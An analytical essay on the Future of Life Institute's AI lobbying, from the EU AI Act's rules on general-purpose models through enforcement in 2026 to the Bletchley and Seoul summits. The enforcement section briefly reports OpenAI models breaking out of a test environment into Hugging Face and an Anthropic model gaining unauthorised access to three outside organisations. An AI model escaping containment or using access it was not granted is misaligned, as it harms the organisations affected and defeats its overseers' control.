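# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute's AI policy lobbying, from the EU AI Act to US state laws

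## The Future of Life Institute and its first campaign in Brussels, 2021–2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. It was founded in 2014, and its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Since 2021 FLI has lobbied governments for binding rules on the most capable AI systems, first in Brussels over the European Union's AI Act, then around the international AI summits, and later in Washington and the US states.

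In its early years, FLI was mainly known for research grants, a campaign against autonomous weapons and the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI governance. Elon Musk was an early donor. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a much larger gift in 2021. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts it at $665.8 million, about thirty times FLI's total revenue in 2024 ($21.3 million).

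The Brussels operation is small by comparison. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, ran FLI's European policy work before he became its director of policy, and Risto Uuk leads its EU research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page on its AI Act website. FLI declared that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024. That sum paid for six lobbyists, who together filled 3.25 full-time posts, and includes salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which cites FLI's own statement. FLI did not have to publish a comparable figure for 2022, because non-commercial bodies have not had to give a lobbying budget in the EU's Transparency Register since 20 September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, an entry on another non-profit.

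### How the draft AI Act worked

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each write their own version. In Parliament, MEPs called rapporteurs steer the text. In the Council, the country holding the presidency does this, and the presidency changes every six months. Negotiators from all three institutions then agree on the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues. The AI Act did not reach trilogues in 2021 or 2022, so FLI had two texts to influence at once, while the Council presidency passed from Slovenia to France to Czechia.

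The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. It sorted AI systems into four classes of risk, described in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), written for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. A few uses, such as social scoring, would be illegal. High-risk uses, including hiring, education, policing and migration, would need a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements before the product goes on sale. Estimates put high-risk uses at 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. Chatbots and deepfakes would have only transparency duties, and systems such as spam filters would have almost no duties. The Act that EU lawmakers signed in June 2024 keeps this risk-based approach, as *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) explains.

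A system's class depended on its intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the idea to product safety law, where it makes sense because a manufacturer normally knows what its product is for. They argue that it also suited the AI that policymakers had in mind in the late 2010s, statistical software such as COMPAS, which American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The Commission laid out its approach in a white paper in February 2020. It kept to that approach even after OpenAI released GPT-3 four months later, a language model that could write, translate and answer questions and had no particular purpose.

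The 2021 draft had no rules for what is now called general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can do many distinct tasks and go into many products. According to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Commission officials had seen no need even to define it, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

For example, suppose a European firm of a dozen people licenses a language model from a large American company and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. EU law distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer (the 2021 draft said "user"), who uses it in its own work. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the 2021 draft makes the small firm the provider of a high-risk system. The firm is responsible for the whole conformity assessment, so it has to vouch for the data, write the technical documentation, and show that the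 tool is accurate and secure. The employers who buy the tool are deployers, with lighter duties. The American company is the only one that knows how the model was made, but it has no obligations under the draft because it sold a model and not a hiring tool.

### From the position paper to the Parliament hearing

FLI began working on the Act before a draft existed. FLI's *EU AI Act* recounts that the institute had commented on the white paper and published an open letter from European AI researchers. FLI formally responded to the proposal on 4 August 2021 with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*.

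FLI did not yet put GPAI first. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, lists a ban on harmful AI manipulation as the first of the paper's ten recommendations, followed by a duty to consider effects on society. The third is that regulators should look at everything a system does instead of classing it by a single use. In Eryk's example of an AI that grades students, the draft would cover the grading but not the same AI's biased recommendations in teaching materials. Brakel (2021), who filed the paper with the Commission, wrote that coming systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", and that the law should therefore require an assessment of all intended uses and foreseeable misuses. This requirement would be hard to meet, because nobody can list every misuse of a system that does nearly everything, and it leaves open which company would do the assessing.

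The Council took up the subject in November 2021, when the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a on general purpose AI systems. This was not much help to FLI, because the draft now pointed towards exempting such systems altogether. FLI's answer was to write the missing articles itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published that March, it defined a GPAI system as one that can perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images or translating, and has "multiple intended and unintended purposes". The provider of such a system would have to:

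- meet Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in full
- meet the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible"
- assess foreseeable misuse, and keep checking for new risks
- give safety information to the companies building on the system, and register it in an EU database
- pass a conformity assessment involving an outside body before putting it on sale.

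In the hiring example, the American company would now be a provider with duties of its own. The small firm adapting the model would normally be one too, since FLI wanted to allow several companies along the chain to count as providers. But the small firm would start from a model whose maker had already tested it and documented the tests.

This argument was about both safety and who would pay for assessments. A single assessment at the source would spare hundreds of smaller companies from attempting their own, and FLI pointed out that the companies at the source were almost all American or Chinese. FLI credited the point about costs to ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI. It was a shrewd argument to put to European politicians, who could support regulation and small business at the same time.

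FLI made the fuller version of its argument in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022. The paper does not mention human extinction, the danger most associated with FLI, though critics in Silicon Valley and the White House have since accused the group of "AI doomerism", according to a 2026 AFP report on Space War. The harms it lists had all already occurred: anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, extremist text, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. Concern about more powerful systems appears only in remarks about surprises, such as GPT-3's ability to write simple programs. The paper's definition of general purpose AI (GPAI) is weaker. FLI's examples include AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, which is hard to reconcile with a test that "hinges on its ability to do several different tasks".

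Tegmark spoke to Parliament by video link on 21 March 2022, at a three-hour hearing of the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties. It was FLI's first appearance there. He concentrated on one demand, that GPAI should have to comply with Article 15. On whether the draft was future-proof enough, he said, "my answer is clear: no" (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). He compared a European company building on a foreign model to an aircraft maker that has to buy an engine it isn't allowed to look inside, and is then solely liable when the plane crashes. The trade publication Science Business reported the comparison, which is cited here from Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems* (2022).

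Others agreed with him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling", and that it made sense to test for accuracy and fairness at the large vendor instead of at many small European integrators. Catelijne Muller, ALLAI's president, compared GPAI to chemicals, whose makers remain responsible even when they cannot know every use. She also pointed MEPs to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, objected that the draft assumed one system, one type of risk and one user. Dragoș Tudorache, who was the most useful ally present because he was one of the two rapporteurs, wanted a "truly horizontal" law with as few exclusions as possible.

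Jones, writing for FLI, describes this as broad agreement, which is probably a little generous. He counts Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights among those who agreed, but in the words he quotes, she was asking for duties on deployers, which is a different matter. He does not mention Lukas Klingholz of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, who is among the six outside speakers listed in the Slovak edition of the European Parliament's minutes, *Zápisnica zo schôdze, ktorá sa konala 21. marca 2022* (2022).

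### The French text and the companies' reply

In the spring, FLI and Lilian Edwards, a law professor working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, held a workshop on GPAI for parliamentary assistants. Uuk explained what these systems were and presented concrete proposals. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists would rather meet assistants than MEPs, because assistants and political advisers write the text.

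In May 2022, the French presidency of the Council proposed bringing GPAI into the Act. According to *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), the French text would require the builder of a GPAI system to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain a risk management system. Schyns adds that the rules were lighter than those for high-risk systems and relied on "internal control", meaning the provider would carry out its own assessment. In the hiring example, the American company would have to test its model and manage its risks, but it would not face the outside check that FLI had wanted. The small firm would still be responsible for the hiring tool as a high-risk product.

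Jones ran the news under the heading "France backs major FLI position", and added that FLI had pressed for the change ever since the first draft. Article 15 was indeed what Tegmark had asked for two months earlier, but it is much less clear how far FLI was responsible for it. ALLAI had made the argument about small firms first, the conservative MEP Axel Voss had already proposed a version of the definition, and several parliamentary committees were working on their own amendments.

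The French text divided the member states, some of which wanted GPAI left out entirely, and alarmed the companies that would have to comply. Google told the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a July 2022 paper, Google argued that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves, and that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. It wanted the companies that adapt a model to a high-risk task to be responsible for compliance. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on GPAI. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, said broad regulation of GPAI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, and in September the US government sent the Czechs an unofficial paper with similar objections.

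Some of this is plainly self-interested, but the main point about the draft is fair. Microsoft argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool is for. Whether training data are representative, for instance, depends on whether the model will be ranking job applicants or translating menus. FLI had partly conceded this with its phrase "to the fullest extent possible". Even Article 15, which FLI wanted applied in full, required accuracy in light of a system's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick, who favour regulating GPAI, similarly liken the later attempts to add it to the Act to fitting a square peg in a round hole. All this suggests that GPAI needed its own requirements, but it doesn't show that the duties belong with the small firm, which knows the purpose but cannot inspect the model.

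The companies also claimed to speak for small business. BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft founded, circulated a letter against the GPAI proposals in September 2022, and Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed it. The European Digital SME Alliance told its members not to sign, because excluding GPAI would leave them with the compliance work. By mid-January 2023 MEPs had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI. Google had 28 of them and Microsoft 14, while FLI was not among the ten most frequent visitors, each of which had at least nine meetings. Most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, so the true numbers were higher.

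In Parliament, the Greens and the Left proposed amendments that would have treated any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk, while the conservative ECR group's amendments would have exempted GPAI as such. Tudorache's liberal Renew group proposed that original providers should comply only with the provisions on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schyns considers Renew's approach close to the big technology companies' position. It also matched, almost word for word, what Tegmark had asked for in March, though FLI's written proposals went a good deal further.

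FLI published a civil society letter on GPAI in October 2022, while the Council was finishing its version of the Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a week before the Council finalised its text. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later blamed this timing for some of the Act's problems, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. The Council's position, adopted in December, would apply some of the high-risk requirements to GPAI but left the hard questions to the Commission, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes. The Commission was to study the effects, consult, and then decide which rules to adapt and how, at least a year and a half later. The Council's text gave FLI more than the 2021 draft had, because it addressed GPAI, but the obligations of the American company in the example still depended on a measure the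 Commission had not yet written.

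## The fight over foundation models in the EU AI Act and the rules that followed, 2023–2026

ChatGPT came out too late to change much in the Council's version of the Act, but Parliament was still writing its own. In March 2023 the rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss objected that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". By June Parliament had settled on a narrower approach, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Its text introduced the term foundation model for a large model, trained on broad data, that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Makers of these models would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. These duties applied regardless of a model's risk category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's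 *AI Act at risk* (2023).

So the Council's text promised rules for GPAI later, Parliament's text already contained some, and the trilogues had to reconcile the two.

### What FLI asked for in July 2023

In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) supported the duties Parliament had proposed but wanted them to cover more systems, and they made five requests. Their list of dangers had grown since 2022. Besides bias and false answers, it now included chemical, biological and cyber weapons held by non-state groups, and systems that plan ahead and act instead of only producing text.

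FLI wanted a single definition of GPAI to cover foundation models and generative AI, with the same duties for all. Brakel and Uuk feared that a separate class for foundation models would encourage providers to keep their models from other businesses, since a model that nobody else built on might fall outside the class. This worry seems overstated, because Parliament's Article 28b covered a foundation model whether its provider sold it alone or inside a finished product. Their objection to the wording was stronger, because Parliament's definition relied on training with "broad data at scale" and might miss future models that learn in simulated environments.

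The request for know-your-customer checks drew on a practice from finance. A GPAI provider would have to ask its business customers what they planned to do with the model, check from time to time that they were doing it, and restrict access if it found a risk. Brakel and Uuk argued that this would stop harm at the source and spare small customers much of the monitoring. Microsoft had already proposed a version for sensitive uses. The checks suit models that customers use through the provider's servers, but it's hard to see how they would apply to a model that anyone can download.

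FLI also wanted an accredited outside body to assess GPAI systems before they went on sale, whereas the Council had accepted internal control by the provider. FLI argued that these models develop abilities their makers don't foresee, and that a flaw in one model reaches every product built on it. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the need for independent audits.

The Council's text also exempted a provider from its obligations if the provider's instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. FLI asked negotiators to delete this exemption because any large company could add such a sentence to its instructions and leave compliance to businesses like the small firm in the hiring example.

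FLI supported Parliament's plan for an EU AI Office and wanted the Office to be an independent agency. National authorities working separately might enforce the Act differently in each country, and FLI feared a "paper tiger". The Office would talk to developers about planned releases, consult civil society, and give vetted researchers access to advanced systems.

Brakel and Uuk answered the objection that all this would hold Europe back by arguing that computing power, data and talent decide who leads in AI. They pointed to commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 under heavy regulation while traffic grew by 5 per cent a year.

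The companies had much better access to decision-makers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market.

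### The crisis of November 2023

In October the Spanish presidency of the Council tried to reconcile the two texts by dividing foundation models into tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would have more, according to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Negotiators were considering having independent auditors regularly vet models in the top tier.

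This compromise collapsed on 9 November. France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting with the Council's technical working group two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that explain how a model works and its limits. A governance body could help check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first, according to The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation*.

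Their main argument was that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. Arthur Mensch, head of the French start-up Mistral, made this argument in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. Mensch said that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though people could write malware in it, and argued that the law should ban the malware instead.

Within days, FLI replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that OpenAI and others charge for access to their models and treat them as products. It added that a model's maker chooses the training data, so a bias in the data will persist whatever the application developer does. This seems right to me as far as the comparison with C goes, because a model may contain instructions for making a pathogen and C does not. But the point about products fits OpenAI better than Mistral, which had released its first model as a free download.

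FLI objected that codes of conduct give nobody the means to detect or remedy a breach. X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. FLI thought model cards added nothing, because Google researchers had introduced them in 2019, companies already used them widely, and developers write them without outside checks. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, called the proposal "regulation-washing".

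FLI exaggerated when it said that the three governments would exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", since the rules for high-risk applications would have remained. FLI's comparison of the rival texts, *Miles Apart* (2023), is more damaging to the governments' case. It found that their joint paper contained fewer provisions on these models than any other proposal, including the position the Council had adopted a year earlier.

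The governments also wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had unusual access for companies of their size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and that its lobbying papers argued for regulating only applications. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, O had said that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one.

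Tegmark argued with O about this on X on 26 November. He wrote that people who have held public office should stay out of "political activities related to their former portfolio", as quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. O had argued in writing that the foundation model rules were "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. This argument about the Act does not answer Tegmark's complaint about O's past office. France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied that the government spoke for private interests and said preventing conflicts of interest was the authority's job, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*.

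### The rules as enacted

By late November the Commission had drafted a compromise that avoided the words "foundation model" but put duties on the makers of powerful "general-purpose AI models". Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks, and the final Act uses the Commission's term.

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must:

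- keep technical documentation for the AI Office
- give the companies building on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

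Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the training tokens (the word fragments it learns from) and then by six. Roughly two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

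6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is well above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text falls below it, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Critics thought the result was too weak. A later article on Verfassungsblog (2023) called the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless" and warned that a compute threshold would miss the smaller models that developers were making more powerful. At the time, perhaps only GPT-4 and a few others crossed the threshold. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

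FLI's requests fared as follows:

| Request of July 2023 | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| One definition for all GPAI | Partly granted | No separate class for foundation models, but two levels of duties |
| Know-your-customer checks | Refused | No duty to check on business customers |
| Third-party conformity assessment | Refused | Providers arrange their own testing |
| No escape by excluding high-risk uses | Granted | GPAI duties apply whatever uses the provider rules out |
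| A new EU AI Office | Partly granted | An AI Office inside the Commission, not an independent agency |

A limited form of the escape clause remained in the Act. Under Article 25, a company that sells a finished AI system and forbids others to turn it into a high-risk one does not have to give its documentation to a firm that does so anyway. Beyond the five requests, FLI had also urged negotiators to put the GPAI rules in the Act itself instead of leaving them to a later Commission measure, and they did.

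### FLI's share of the credit

Negotiators refused outright two of FLI's five requests, neither of which was in Parliament's text or the Council's. At least one institution had already adopted what FLI sought in the other three. FLI did not ask for a compute threshold in its July paper, but RCG, a Spanish-language research group on catastrophic risks, did in its own trilogue paper. In *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, Open Future claims credit for the tiers, stating that the Spanish compromise included key elements of its July proposal.

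ChatGPT probably did more than any of these groups to make lawmakers take GPAI seriously, but it wasn't the only cause. France had added GPAI to the Council's text six months before ChatGPT was released, and FLI had been pressing the issue since 2021.

FLI's best claim to influence in 2023 is its March open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Parliament's negotiators responded in April with their own letter, committing themselves to "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" (quoted in Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, 2023). But that same month the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a brief with five considerations for regulating GPAI, signed by more than 60 experts. One was that developers should not escape responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer, which is also FLI's point about the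 escape clause.

FLI again had allies in the November crisis. ControlAI, a new campaign group, fought the proposed exemption, and AI experts wrote to the German government. FLI cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 enterprises, to rebut the claim that business wanted the models left unregulated. Parliament's negotiators mattered most because they could refuse a deal. FLI helped put GPAI on the agenda early and keep it there, but it is hard to name a clause in the final rules that would be missing without FLI's work.

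### The code of practice and the omnibus

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can sign to show they comply. This code is backed by law, unlike the ones France, Germany and Italy had wanted, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

The companies therefore fought over the drafts. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Two campaign groups complained that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. The Commission denied that the companies had greater access, Euronews (2025) reported. The final code appeared in July 2025, two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The code asks signatories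 to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. This is the closest EU equivalent to the outside assessment FLI had requested.

FLI itself objects to the companies' voluntary promises in general. Reviewers for its July 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral received a failing grade. The finding supports what FLI argued in 2023 about codes without sanctions, but it comes from FLI's own index and so is not independent evidence.

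In 2026 the EU also amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The package postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duties of GPAI providers stayed in force, and enforcement began on schedule. Before the package was adopted, the European Commission said it would also give the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on GPAI models.

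The delay has reversed the situation in the hiring example. The American company has had duties since August 2025, while the small firm can wait until December 2027.

### Enforcement from August 2026

In April 2026 the Commission consulted on the procedure for evaluating GPAI models and for proceedings that can end in fines. FLI's response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk 2026), welcomed the initiative. The procedure matters to FLI because an evaluation under Article 92 lets outsiders examine a model. These evaluations happen only when the Commission orders them, whereas FLI had wanted outside assessment to be a condition of sale.

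Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The first test had already come in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

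On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

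In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The subjects she listed match those of August, so these may well be the same requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Microsoft lobbied for such an exemption in 2023, while FLI wanted developers to tell the AI Office about their release plans for systems still in development.

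## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the charge that Big Tech distracted the world

While the AI Act was going through Brussels, FLI was also trying to slow AI development everywhere else. Its open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reports that the early signatories included Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

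No pause followed the letter, and six months later Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate one. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people were already anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and that his main goal was to make them feel safe raising the question. This explanation was convenient for him because nobody had granted his request, but FLI had some evidence for it, including Senate hearings and the reply from the European Parliament's negotiators. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was less impressed, and wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that "no new laws have passed".

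By then Tegmark wanted "an FDA for AI", an agency that companies would have to convince of their products' safety before selling them, as drug makers must in the United States. He also wanted checks on who buys AI chips in bulk, and clear liability for companies whose systems cause massive harm. The next chance to press for these measures was a summit the British government had called for November. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, was "pretty hopeful" that the summit was now the best bet for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

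### Bletchley, November 2023

FLI sent the British government a draft declaration for the summit to adopt. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating countries would agree to:

- meet again every six months
- require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release
- monitor large concentrations of computing power
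- restrict open-source release of models above certain levels of capability
- set up a working group to design a global agency for advanced AI.

FLI's plan for after the summit went further and included licences for large training runs. FLI also urged Britain to invite China, and Tegmark said that no country or group should be a "second-tier" participant.

China attended, along with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They agreed to study these risks together, to develop policies suited to each country, and to meet again in 2024. They did not agree to audits, licences or an agency, and they asked governments to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate"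 approach. FLI got most of what it had wanted from the summit on establishing how serious the risks were, but almost nothing of what it had wanted on binding law.

The summit's discussions went further than its declaration. One roundtable, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, dealt with loss of control over AI. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought current models posed no existential risk but could not rule it out for future ones. They also mentioned a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development. Britain published this account as the summit's chair, not as its own policy. Still, ministers and companies were discussing a pause eight months after FLI had asked for one, which is better evidence than the Senate hearings that the letter had made the idea respectable.

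Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found that he gave few details. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the time, criticized the declaration for neglecting existential risk but called the summit a success because two more would follow.

### Seoul, May 2024

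The second summit took place in May 2024, the month FLI had suggested, and FLI again published recommendations beforehand. Sixteen technology companies signed voluntary safety commitments, under which they would publish the level of risk at which they would not release a model. Brakel responded that "goodwill alone is not sufficient", according to FLI's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders' declaration called for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, making economic growth and access for poorer countries goals alongside safety. Twenty-seven states and the EU signed the ministers' closing text.

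In an interview with *The Guardian* at the Seoul summit, Tegmark accused the big technology companies of drawing attention away from existential risk to "distract and delay", so that governments would not seriously regulate them. He compared this to the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying against controls on smoking. He had also discussed whether "Big Tech" was following "Big Tobacco" in an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on*.

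Not all of FLI's staff were as pessimistic as Tegmark. Imane Bello, who led its work on the summits, wrote a week later, "I think it was a success." The two views are compatible if Bello was judging the summit as a step in a process and Tegmark was judging the subject of the conversation, but it is odd that FLI reported both in the same newsletter.

### Did the subject change?

Tegmark's charge combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that attention shifted from extinction to a broader idea of safety, that industry lobbying caused the shift, and that the shift delayed binding rules.

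Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the declaration FLI drafted for the summit contains the words "extinction" or "existential". Prominent figures in AI had used such language in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", quoted in The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*. The Bletchley Declaration covers bias, privacy and fairness before it gets to catastrophe. FLI wrote of "potentially catastrophic consequences", which is very close to the wording the governments adopted.

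The two summits differed less than Tegmark's charge implies. The Seoul declaration's title listed other goals alongside safety, but the ministers' text named models that evade human oversight as a possible severe risk, the danger Tegmark cares about most. The emphasis shifted between November 2023 and May 2024, but I don't think the subject changed.

### Did lobbying change it?

Companies lobbied heavily on the AI Act, and FLI blamed that lobbying for the crisis of November 2023. The recorded meetings in Brussels show companies trying to lighten the duties in that one law, but those meetings provide little evidence about who set the agenda of the Seoul summit.

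Executives' public statements mostly count against Tegmark's charge that Big Tech distracted the world from extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. In July 2023 two of OpenAI's leading researchers wrote that nobody knew how to prevent a superintelligent AI "from going rogue", as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes. The charge fits other parts of the industry better. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has dismissed the apocalyptic view of AI as a "fake vision" and expects AI to be "a lot like the internet".

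Governments and researchers also had reasons to broaden the agenda that did not come from lobbyists, including concern about discrimination and job losses. Governments wanted the economic benefits of AI, and had written this into the Bletchley Declaration. Researchers wanted attention for harms already happening. After Bletchley, the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, from Britain's four national academies, asked governments to address both immediate effects on people's lives and longer-term existential concerns. At the summit, participants in a roundtable on AI in society used the phrase "existential threat" about democracy and civil rights, not human survival.

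Economic aims are hard to separate fully from lobbying. France, which hosted the next summit, had fought the EU's foundation model rules to protect Mistral, whose main lobbyist was a former French minister. A government can act for its companies because they lobbied it, because it wants growth, or both. This is consistent with some industry influence on the summits, but not with the coordinated diversion that the tobacco comparison suggests.

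### Did it delay binding rules?

Events in Europe are awkward for Tegmark's charge, because the EU gave its AI Act final approval in the same week as the Seoul summit. The Act places binding duties on developers of the models he worries about, and the EU kept those duties on schedule when it later postponed other parts of the Act.

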